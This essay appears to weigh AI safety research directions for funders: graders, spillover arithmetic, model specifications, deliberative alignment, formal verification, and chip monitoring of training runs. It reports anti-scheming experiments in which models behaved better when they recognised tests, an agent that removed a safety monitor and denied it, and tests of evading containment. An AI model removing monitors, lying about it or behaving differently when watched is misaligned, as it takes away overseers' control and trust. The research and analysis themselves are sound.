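Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 20 right. Its grader accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so it accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Training on the accepted answers would reinforce mistakes more often than right answers. A grader that accepts just as many right answers but only 5 per cent of wrong ones would accept 18 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The same arithmetic applies to questions about safety, law or advertising.

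A new grader adds most in fields where nothing else can check the work. An AI judge of arguments would do little to improve a model's programming, because programmers already have automatic tests. It would add much more in safety strategy, but also in management consulting and much of legal practice, where companies will pay for graders. A funder should therefore expect a general method for grading work that is hard to judge to have large spillover beyond safety, and should expect companies to develop much of it themselves. A set of expert judgements on safety arguments is less useful to companies.

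### Bringing safety skills forward

Graders may not be enough if people run out of time to use them. Greenblatt and Stastny consider what happens if companies defer to AI, meaning that AI systems do nearly all the work of building safe successors, managing outside threats and choosing a strategy. People could need months or years to check a project that would take them years to do. Greenblatt and Stastny think that deferring in a hurry would be very dangerous, but perhaps the best option left for a developer that can't get more time.

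They would defer to a system only slightly more capable than the job requires. A weaker model is easier to contain and less likely to be scheming, which means pretending to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own. But companies may produce models that are excellent at AI research long before they produce models that can judge a confused argument about strategy. A developer that needed such judgement would then have to train a stronger and more dangerous model.

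Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI models to gain the skills that safety work needs sooner, such as conceptual research and making decisions when feedback is poor. Developers could train models on tasks that need judgement but can be scored, such as forecasting. They could also collect expert feedback on philosophical or strategic work, and test which training transfers to the skills they want. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that this might somewhat speed up AI in general. They see much less reason for safety researchers to make AI generally more useful.

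In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2026) aims for a pause rather than a handover. An AI that was good at strategy might realise that letting AI systems improve themselves was too dangerous, and help people stop it. Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but fears that this may be too hard. Strategy offers equally little feedback, but its goal is clearer, and developers can start with simpler strategic problems that are easier to train on. Dai doesn't want AI systems to refuse work on their own initiative, because companies could train the refusal away. The plan also requires systems near human level to be aligned, because better strategy could help misaligned ones take over.

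One commenter on Dai's proposal pointed out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the ability to coordinate the world. Another worry is that the leading companies will have the best models and the most computing power, so they could out-argue the campaigners for a pause. Defenders would answer this by training models to assess whether a pause is justified instead of training them to lobby, since assessment helps whichever side is right.

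A company may not want that assessment. Greenblatt and Stastny note that an AI with good judgement might tell a company that it has been very reckless, which gives the company a reason to train the judgement out or never develop it. Careful developers are more likely to keep a model that gives unwelcome advice, so they should gain more from work on this ability, though the companies that most need the advice can also remove it most easily.

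### Plausible but wrong safety research

Slop is AI output that looks good at first glance but is wrong. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) discusses a scenario in which a company asks an early but powerful AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI, which need not be scheming, gives a convincing but false answer, the company believes it, and nobody notices the mistake until the superintelligence exists.

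Demski concludes that safety researchers should work on some abilities they would normally leave alone. Models should correct their mistakes instead of defending them, apply what they know in every context, and recognise when they don't know something. The post's evidence is partly out of date. When Demski asked models for new proofs, they gave circular arguments, but AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks line by line. The danger remains for arguments about how a future system will behave, which Demski's scenario depends on and no program can check.

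A critic replied that "AI that produces slop" is almost another name for AI that doesn't work very well. The critic argued that if an AI's safety ideas are slop, its ideas for improving itself should be too, and nothing dangerous will come of them. Demski answered that slop would do more damage to safety research than to capability research. Developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model's current performance and discard the changes that fail, but they can't test for harm that appears several generations later.

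The critic also doubted that it matters how an AI fails to solve alignment, since people will build superintelligence anyway. Demski conceded that the case depends on this point, because an honest "I don't know" is better than a false solution only if it makes the company stop. If the leading companies would go ahead whatever their AI concluded, Demski agrees that sharing almost any capability insight with them is a bad idea. Work against slop protects careful developers from their own mistakes, but it gives reckless developers a better product.

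### How much spillover the plan could bear

A calculation shows when it would help for AI to learn to do safety research sooner. Suppose that AI becomes good at safety research in month 24 and that dangerous AI arrives in month 30. People do one unit of safety research a month until month 24, and then AI raises the pace to m units a month. If m is 5, the total by month 30 is 24 + 5 × 6 = 54 units.

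Suppose that a project brings the safety skills forward by a months, and that spillover brings dangerous AI forward by b months. The total changes by

(m − 1)·a − m·b

With a = 3 and b = 0.5, the total rises by 9.5 units. If dangerous AI also arrives three months earlier, the total falls by 3 units, because the period of AI-assisted research stays the same length and people lose three months of their own research. The project adds to the total only if the transfer rate, b/a, is below 1 − 1/m.

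| Pace of safety research with AI's help (m) | Highest transfer rate at which the project helps |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 17% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 5 times | 80% |

A careful developer that assigns its AI systems to safety research could reach a high m. A reckless developer will use its systems to build the next model, so its m stays close to 1 and even a little spillover makes the project harmful. The plan also depends on the careful developer using its advantage well. It could stop training at a smaller, safer model that has the judgement it needs. If it instead trains until a fixed date, it ends up with a model as large as it would have built anyway, but better at strategy, including strategy against its overseers.

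The formula counts only research that AI can speed up. Opponents of the plan point to work that mainly needs calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing hardware that lets outsiders verify how companies use their chips. Such work loses b months whatever m is. One opponent doubts that AI systems from six months in the future would help people working in Congress pass bills much faster, but thinks they would help AI companies a lot.

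### When developers cannot trust the results

An AI that does excellent safety research is of little use if people don't trust it enough to rely on its work. Opponents of the plan think this lack of trust is a bigger limit than research skill. Models still flatter users and depart from their developers' instructions, while their research skill will probably improve with general ability anyway. The opponents would rather work on trust directly, for example by stopping models from recognising tests.

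Defenders reply that more able AI researchers would speed up that work too. They also argue that present models are aligned well enough that making them more skilled would help. In their experience, Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for empirical alignment research than Opus 4.1 was. Alignment research also has spillover, as RLHF showed, so they see no alternative that avoids it.

Greenblatt and Stastny assume that somebody else deals with scheming, but their risk estimates help show which developers need which research. On the current path, they think slightly more of the risk comes from AI systems that lack the necessary judgement, skill or broad alignment than from schemers. For a developer that tries hard to reduce risk and has months to spare, they expect schemers to account for most of the remaining risk. A funder who wants to help the most careful developers should therefore pay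 for detecting and preventing scheming before better philosophy. Better judgement would do more for developers in the middle, who want to act responsibly but have to hurry.

### Whether safety skills come apart from research skills

The main disagreement is over how much this work would also help capability research. Opponents argue that the same weaknesses hold back both safety and capability research. Current models reason badly about messy concepts and are unreliable when no right answer is available. A model without those faults might also be better at choosing research directions or designing new architectures.

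Defenders answer that experiments eventually test capability research, but not much of philosophy. Deciding what an AI's values should be, for example, takes skills that have little to do with predicting how a training run will turn out. Defenders also distinguish philosophical ability from creativity. An automatic grader can find and reward one correct solution among a billion attempts at a maths problem, but nobody can find the one original idea in a billion philosophy essays. Someone who wanted more inventive AI researchers would therefore train on maths and programming, and consider philosophy last.

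They draw an analogy to Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it better at debating ethics in English. Similarly, a model may need only a modest amount of expert data to apply its existing abilities to philosophy.

The opponents' best example is the phrase "let's think step by step", an addition to a prompt that looked harmless. It is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which companies later built into their models' training. Training on logic puzzles has similarly improved scores on unrelated maths tests. A new way to get good philosophy out of a model might also spread to other uses, even if its inventors used it only for philosophy.

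Defenders consider these cases exceptions. When they suggest a philosophy dataset to capabilities researchers, the researchers usually reply that it is too far from what customers do to help much. The defenders concede that techniques generalise by default, so they would rather produce data, test questions and instructions for AI graders. They suggest, for example, giving philosophers microphones and recording their discussions. A funder could apply the same reasoning by preferring material about a particular subject to new training methods.

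### An experiment with expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) shows how little subject material may be enough. The researchers used expert ratings of critiques, each of which attacks an argument about a topic such as decision theory or AI risk. They asked an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The model's rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave to each:

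0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 9·p₉

The researchers trained the model to concentrate its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating. Training only on the model's average rating would have been a mistake, because a model can produce an average of 5 by putting half its probability on 1 and half on 9.

They measured how often the model put two critiques in the wrong order, giving some pairs more weight. Across five ways of dividing the data, training Qwen for three passes through fewer than 400 critiques closed about half of the gap between it and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training on one division of the data cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

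The untrained model also gave top marks to some critiques in a set that the expert considered nearly worthless, including 29 per cent of those written by AI and 10 per cent of those written by people. After training, it gave top marks to none of them. The AI-written critiques had already passed a filter of AI judges, which made them more likely than average to fool a model.

The improvement survived when another model reworded the critiques, and with longer training it also carried over to Mandarin translations, so the model had learned more than the wording of its examples. But it had learned only to judge arguments. Using it to train a model that writes them may not work, because the writer could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The result supports the claim that this skill is easy to improve, but the researchers did not test whether training made Qwen better at AI research, so the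 transfer rate is still unknown.

### What companies will build anyway

Opponents say defenders contradict themselves by claiming that safety skills are easy to improve because companies neglect them, and that spillover hardly matters because companies have already found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if safety skills can be improved separately from general abilities. In that case, the earlier argument about what others would have done anyway supports the project, because companies would soon have made any general improvement themselves but might have neglected the safety skills for longer.

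These skills are improving, however. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. The largest contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score on this test is the correlation between its ratings of the arguments and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Another test checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it avoids rating "A and B" as more likely than A. The third covers decision theory, and Claude Fable 5 already gets 98 per cent of it right.

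The index gives the first test a weight of 60 per cent and the others 20 per cent each. Because experts disagree with one another, a perfect judge would score only about 85 on the first test, so the highest realistic total is 0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Emery Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the limit of the first test within about a year. A project that needs two years to produce similar data would probably finish too late to matter. Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so a high score partly measures agreement with her, although other experts who rated the same arguments mostly agreed with her ratings.

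Defenders of the plan worry less about speeding up AI research, because companies already train models directly to do it. The faster that ability grows, the less time a small improvement saves. If models' efficiency at AI research doubled every three months, a philosophy dataset that raised it by 1 per cent would save a little over a day of ordinary progress, and one that raised it by 10 per cent would save about 12 days.

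Judging safety research is still hard for models. On a test of picking the better of two empirical safety proposals, Claude Fable 5 was right 60 per cent of the time at its highest effort. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and experts would score an estimated 77 per cent. Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to push hardest on work with quick feedback, which would leave useful work for outsiders in this area.

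By the same reasoning, spillover is more worrying when it improves abilities that would help an AI take over but are of little use to customers, such as finding flaws in the measures developers use to contain a misaligned model. Companies are not deliberately training those abilities, so an outside project that improved them by accident could make a large difference. Defenders of the plan consider this a much more serious risk than faster AI research. A dataset about AI risk strategy is more likely to improve these abilities than one about moral philosophy.

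### How to measure the transfer

An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would start with identical copies of a capable model and train one on expert-rated philosophy and safety arguments. A control copy would get the same amount of expert-rated material on an unrelated subject. Both copies would then take these tests:

- Writing and judging arguments on topics absent from the training data.
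- Choosing experiments for AI research.
- Finding ways round the measures that contain a misaligned model, with the researchers keeping the details secret.

The results can be compared only in a common unit, such as months of ordinary progress. Suppose the trained copy's advantage in judging arguments equals six months of progress, and its advantage in AI research is 10 per cent, or about 12 days of progress if efficiency doubles every three months. The transfer rate is then about 7 per cent, which is below every limit in the table above. A rate of 60 per cent would rule the project out unless AI made safety research at least two and a half times as fast. Choosing experiments is only one part of AI research, so the researchers should repeat the calculation with tests of other parts. They should also test models of several sizes, because training may transfer more widely in larger ones.

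This would measure the effect of the data but not of the training method, and "let's think step by step" spread because it was a method. To test the method, the researchers could train a third copy the same way on expert ratings of AI research proposals instead of philosophy. If that copy improved at AI research much more than it would with the methods companies already use, it might be safe to share the philosophy data but not the training method. A large rise in the containment test score would be a reason to stop even if the transfer to AI research was small.

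## Written specifications and machine-checked proofs

Developers can use expert ratings to show a model, one example at a time, what they consider good work. They can also write a specification, an explicit statement of what a system should do. Some specifications are in ordinary prose, which can cover almost any situation but leaves room for interpretation. Others are in a formal language, so a computer can check a proof that a system meets them. This method, called formal verification, works only for properties that someone can state exactly.

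### Rules in prose

Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Its central part is a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can change defaults, such as the tone of an answer, but cannot override a small set of hard rules, such as the rule against helping to make a bomb. Short examples show how to apply the rules. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business.

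In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which explains the reasons for the values it sets out. According to Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, it is written primarily for Claude itself, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October changes widened the difference.

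### Training a model to follow a text

A model doesn't follow a text just because its developer has published one. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training examples and to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. OpenAI researchers developed a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to apply written rules as it reasons:

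1. Developers sort requests into categories, such as privacy, and write a policy for each category.
2. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A grading model that can also see the policy discards poor responses.
4. The developers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it.
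5. Reinforcement learning rewards further answers that comply with the policy.

In the last step, the OpenAI researchers hid the model's reasoning from the grader to reduce the model's incentive to write reasoning that merely looked compliant.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, used the method against deception. They trained models on a short text that forbids covert actions, such as lying to an overseer or secretly breaking a rule, and then ran 26 tests that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini. But the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this recognition reduces covert actions. The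 improvement in ordinary use is therefore probably smaller than in these tests.

Other developers can copy the method with few resources. *STAR-1* (2025) is an open version that uses only about 1,000 training examples, and its policies draw on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Training on these examples raised safety scores by 40 per cent on average and lowered reasoning scores by about 1 per cent. One model can write the example reasoning for another to learn from. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) lists several projects that used a different model as the teacher, and found that larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses. A small company can therefore use a stronger open model to teach its own model much of the skill.

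The procedure works with any text a developer gives it. A company could use it to make a model refuse to help criminals, recommend the company's own products or defend a ruling party. Business customers want models that follow their rules reliably, so careful and reckless developers both have reason to adopt it. Like feedback training, the procedure gives neither group an advantage. It makes the bad principal problem worse when the text's writer has harmful goals.

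### What outsiders can do with a public text

Once a developer has published its rules, outsiders can tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault or something the developer intended. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, in the week before the October update to its Model Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The updated spec requires models to support oversight, so OpenAI could not claim the behaviour was intended if it happened again.

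Publication also lets outsiders see changes to the rules. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found, among other changes, that OpenAI had downgraded its rule on controlling side effects, so users can now override it. The change may make little practical difference, but nobody outside the company could have questioned it if the text had been secret.

A vague specification is much less useful for checking whether a model follows it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in a hard case. Leaving more to a model's judgement may improve its behaviour in cases the rules don't cover, but it also makes it harder to prove that the model has departed from the specification.

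The texts also leave gaps in coverage. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's mainline, general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and the company acknowledges that these models do not yet fully follow them. An outsider who finds a mismatch between the rules and a model's behaviour can't easily tell whether the company has broken a commitment or is still working towards it. OpenAI has released test scenarios to help track these mismatches, covering as many of the rules as possible. In OpenAI's own tests, newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

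A published specification favours careful developers only if customers, journalists or regulators compare models with it and act on what they find. A careful developer that publishes a precise specification accepts some embarrassment when its models violate it, and the expense of correcting them. A reckless developer can publish vague principles, or copy Anthropic's constitution, which anyone may reuse under its licence, and never train its models to follow them. If nobody compares the models with the specifications, both developers get the same credit.

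### Specification, world model and verifier

Even a good set of tests can miss a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use that example to argue that dangerous systems need a quantitative guarantee. Their framework has three components:

- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
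- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world around it.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the chance that it fails.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. Specifications range from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that would cover everything people want in every context). Prose that a black-box AI interprets, such as the Model Spec, is at level 2. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Improvised testing is at level 1, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a developer knows how much of the range of possible cases it has not yet covered. Nobody has to understand the AI that produced a piece of work, because the guarantee comes from checking the work itself.

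An invented example shows how the components fit together. A controller fills a town's water tank, which overflows at 100 centimetres.

- Specification: the water level never exceeds 100 cm.
- World model: in each minute, the level rises by 1 to 3 cm if the inlet is open, and falls by 0 to 2 cm if it is closed.
- Controller: at the start of each minute, open the inlet if the level is 95 cm or lower, and otherwise close it.

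The proof is by induction. Suppose the level is now at most 100 cm. If it is 95 cm or lower, the inlet opens and the level reaches at most 98 cm. If it is above 95 cm, the inlet closes and the level doesn't rise. In both cases the level is still at most 100 cm a minute later, so a tank that starts below the limit never overflows.

A computer could check this proof in an instant, but the town could still have trouble with its water:

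| What goes wrong | What the proof establishes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Someone installs a controller that never opens the inlet | The tank never overflows, which is true | The town runs out of water |
| The specification limits the sensor's reading instead of the water level | The reading never exceeds 100 cm, which is true | The sensor sticks at 90 cm, the inlet stays open and the tank overflows |
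| A new pump can raise the level by 8 cm a minute | The tank never overflows with the old pump | The level can reach 103 cm |

The first fault disappears if the specification also requires the level to stay above 20 cm. The original controller meets that requirement too, if the tank starts above 20 cm, because it refills the tank whenever the level is 95 cm or lower. But somebody has to think of the requirement. Without it, an AI that searches for any controller with a valid proof may well find the one that never opens the inlet, because that controller is the easiest to prove safe.

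Errors in the world model add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose that the tank's world model has a one in a million chance of being wrong in any minute. The proof's safety guarantee then has only a 59 per cent chance of holding for a full year. If the chance of error is one in a billion, this rises to 99.95 per cent. Attackers can also deliberately make the world model wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formally verified systems that hackers defeated by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs had assumed was sound.

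### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies that an AI's action is safe before allowing it.

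In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than expected, so companies would probably soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking specifications, models and proofs.

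ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress had proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), therefore focuses on making society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for teams that build and verify security-critical components.

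Cancelling the specialised AI applied the counterfactual test well, because companies were about to build most of what the money would have bought. Abandoning the gatekeeper is a greater loss to anyone who wants to restrain reckless developers, because a universal gatekeeper would have applied to their systems too. Secure software only limits the damage those systems can do.

There is good evidence that verified software resists attack. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the amount of work required. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that its proof had taken about 11 person-years and 200,000 lines, for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

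### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language with highly automated proofs, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs in Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the model must supply more of the proof. On an older Dafny benchmark, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

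*VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) scores models' code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 Lean tasks. Proofs were the bottleneck in mid-2025, when the best model in the original tests wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51 per cent, but a successful proof for only 3.6 per cent.

Leading models have since become far better at writing proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, about 85 times as long as the seL4 proof. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification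 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version posted later that month was only 76,000 lines long. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People could trust the result without reading 17 million lines because the program that checks a Lean proof is comparatively small, and the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once its terms are defined. Mathematicians had also agreed on its meaning long before anyone could prove it. Most software has no such agreed statement of what it should do. Somebody has to decide what a firewall should let through, and a proof checker can't verify that the decision matches what the owner wanted. Ammann therefore expects that as proofs grow, people will need to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions.

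### Spillover into mathematics and coding

A proof checker is also an excellent grader for training. Apart from rare bugs, it accepts only correct proofs, so a developer can let a model make thousands of attempts and train it on the few that succeed.

The signal is exact only about whether a program meets its specification. For example, a program that is supposed to sort a list meets the requirement "the output is in ascending order" if it always returns an empty list. A model trained on that specification would learn to cheat with a valid proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Better specifications make training more effective, so even writing specifications, the scarce part of the work, has some spillover.

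ARIA intends some of this: Dalrymple wants AI companies to train models with the open-source tools, so that the models get better at formal reasoning and the tools become more useful. To limit the danger, Dalrymple and colleagues had earlier suggested training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it do nothing except prove theorems. Such a system would learn little about the outside world. Companies have instead taught formal proof to general models such as Claude, so any gains from proof training go to systems that also write software and act on the internet.

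Even so, a funder should discount this spillover heavily. Companies were already competing to prove famous theorems and automate programming, with far more money than ARIA, so the tools probably make those abilities arrive only slightly sooner. The safety gain is harder to replace when a failure mainly hurts third parties, such as a town whose water is cut off by hackers.

Skill at reasoning about code also helps attackers find weaknesses, but making proofs easier to produce should help defenders more, provided that defenders replace old software quickly enough. A defender has to rule out every flaw, and a proof can rule out a whole class of them. An attacker needs only one flaw and can look for it by testing the program, without a proof.

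### Safety properties that resist formal statement

The main objection to formal verification is that the most important safety properties are too vague or complicated to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm in normal conditions but stop doing so once an AI tries to minimise the substitute.

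Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ways round some of these difficulties. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anything, even if they can't define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Instead of predicting what a person will do, they can list everything the person might do and prove that the system is safe in every case. The guarantee is sound if the list is complete, but a long list may rule out nearly every useful action, such as driving past pedestrians who might step into the road.

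They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is true but doesn't help much, because the guarantee requires a model that people can check, and an AI's own model may be far too complicated for that.

A better reply is that many valuable uses don't need a definition of harm. Examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area, and machines that cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens. Each has a narrow specification, although the last depends on a list of pathogens that somebody must keep up to date.

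I think this reply justifies funding secure software and hardware, but not the original hope of guaranteeing that a general AI system is safe. A verified firewall blocks intruders, but it doesn't stop a misaligned assistant with permission to send emails from sending a harmful one. Prose rules, oversight and tests of behaviour still have to cover everything an AI may do with its legitimate access.

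### Who would adopt them

Verified software is most like Project C in the earlier risk calculation. Careful and reckless organisations will both install a verified firewall if it is cheap and doesn't slow their systems, and the firewall protects a power station from attack whoever built the attacker's AI. Verified software doesn't favour careful developers, but it may lower total risk more than a method that does. For this to happen, the verified version mainly needs to be as easy to use and maintain as the software it replaces.

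A gatekeeper for a powerful AI would have a much higher safety tax, because the AI could do only what someone had modeled and verified. Careful developers might accept this for dangerous tasks, but reckless ones would not unless a law, an insurer or a major customer required it. Without such a requirement, a gatekeeper could slow careful developers and let reckless ones get ahead.

Public money can lower that tax, since much of the cost comes only once. Suppose specifications and tools cost £10 million to develop, verifying each system then costs £0.5 million, and thorough testing costs £2 million per system. A developer that pays for everything saves money only once it has verified seven systems. If a funder pays the £10 million and publishes the results, verification is cheaper than testing from the first system. Proofs also help when rivals distrust each other, because each can check the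 other's proof without relying on its word.

Companies will pay for better ways to make models obey prose specifications, so a funder adds more by supporting people who compare models with their published rules. Even without outside money, companies will probably make AI better at finding proofs, so that money should go to finding mistakes in formal specifications. An applicant with a tool for finding such mistakes could plant faults like those in the water tank example in a set of specifications, then report how many of the faults reviewers find with and without the tool.

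## Evaluations and systems that verify what developers do

Verification infrastructure is the hardware, software and audit arrangements that let outsiders check claims about what a company does with its computers, such as a claim that it has kept a promise not to train a larger model. A machine-checked proof can convince a rival that a program is safe, but it can't show whether the company has kept such a promise.

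Research on verifying what developers do may favour careful developers more clearly than any other safety work. A company that would like to slow down usually can't tell whether its competitors would do the same, and in the race models, this is why it keeps going. If it can prove its own restraint and check theirs, it can slow down with less fear of losing the lead. A reckless company has no restraint to prove and has to spend resources hiding what it does. Spillover into AI capabilities should also be small. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge that a way of attesting how much computing power a training run used probably wouldn't make AI more capable.

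Verification gives careful developers an advantage only if somebody requires or rewards proof of what they did. If no regulator, customer or rival acts on that proof, keeping records leaves the careful company with an expense that the reckless one avoids. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that responsible companies could already publish fingerprints of their training records, though this wouldn't prove that they hadn't trained other models in secret.

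### Monitoring the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which is hard to hide. Shavit proposes using those chips to check rules on large training runs, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with nuclear power aren't making weapons. The system has four parts:

1. A chip registry. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips, so governments could count the chips at the source, record who owns each one and update the record when an owner sells it.
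2. On-chip logging. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It then saves a hash, a short code computed from the copy. The owner keeps the copy and can't alter it later without changing the code.
3. Training records. The developer keeps the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. For every hash that inspectors find, it must produce a record of training that leads to those weights.
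4. Inspections. Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

Inspectors can check the record of a training run without repeating the whole run, which would take as much computing as the original. They can start from one saved version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training, and see whether the result is close to the next saved version. The match won't be exact, because small hardware errors make even identical runs diverge. Both sides would do this on a computer cluster that they trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors would never need to see the developer's data or weights.

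A genuine record would show how much computing power the run used, what the model was trained on and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Inspectors could also test the finished model inside the cluster.

A rule about training also requires a way to recognise it. According to Gan, cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or only running one (inference). Snapshots could also help, since a model that only answers customers keeps the same weights from one snapshot to the next. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from inference, because the model spends much of the training run generating answers and changes its weights only in between.

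Other uses of the same chips, such as climate modeling, are harder to handle because Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell them from AI training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### How many records to check

Suppose that 1 per cent of a company's records would reveal a violation, and that inspectors check 300 at random. The chance that they find at least one is

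1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of records inspectors need to sample depends on the share that are incriminating and hardly at all on the total. If one record in 100 is incriminating, 300 samples work about as well for ten million records as for 100,000. If only one in 1,000 is incriminating, inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same confidence.

Shavit's formula also allows for chips that took part in a forbidden run but happened to save no snapshot of it. If inspectors sample once over the length of the run, the number of chips they need is

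ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−f·t)))

where P is the chance of detection they want, q is the share of the owner's chips used in the run, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and t is the length of the run in days.

For example, a run that needs 115,000 chip-days on Nvidia's H100 chips takes about 3,800 chips if the developer wants to finish in 30 days. If the chips' owner has 100,000 of them, the run uses 3.8 per cent. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used for the run has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one during it. A chip chosen at random from the owner's stock then has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspectors need to check about 63 chips every 30 days, or roughly 770 a year, for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run.

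The table gives Shavit's figures for the number of inspections needed each year. The two larger models are projections.

| Training run | Operations | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
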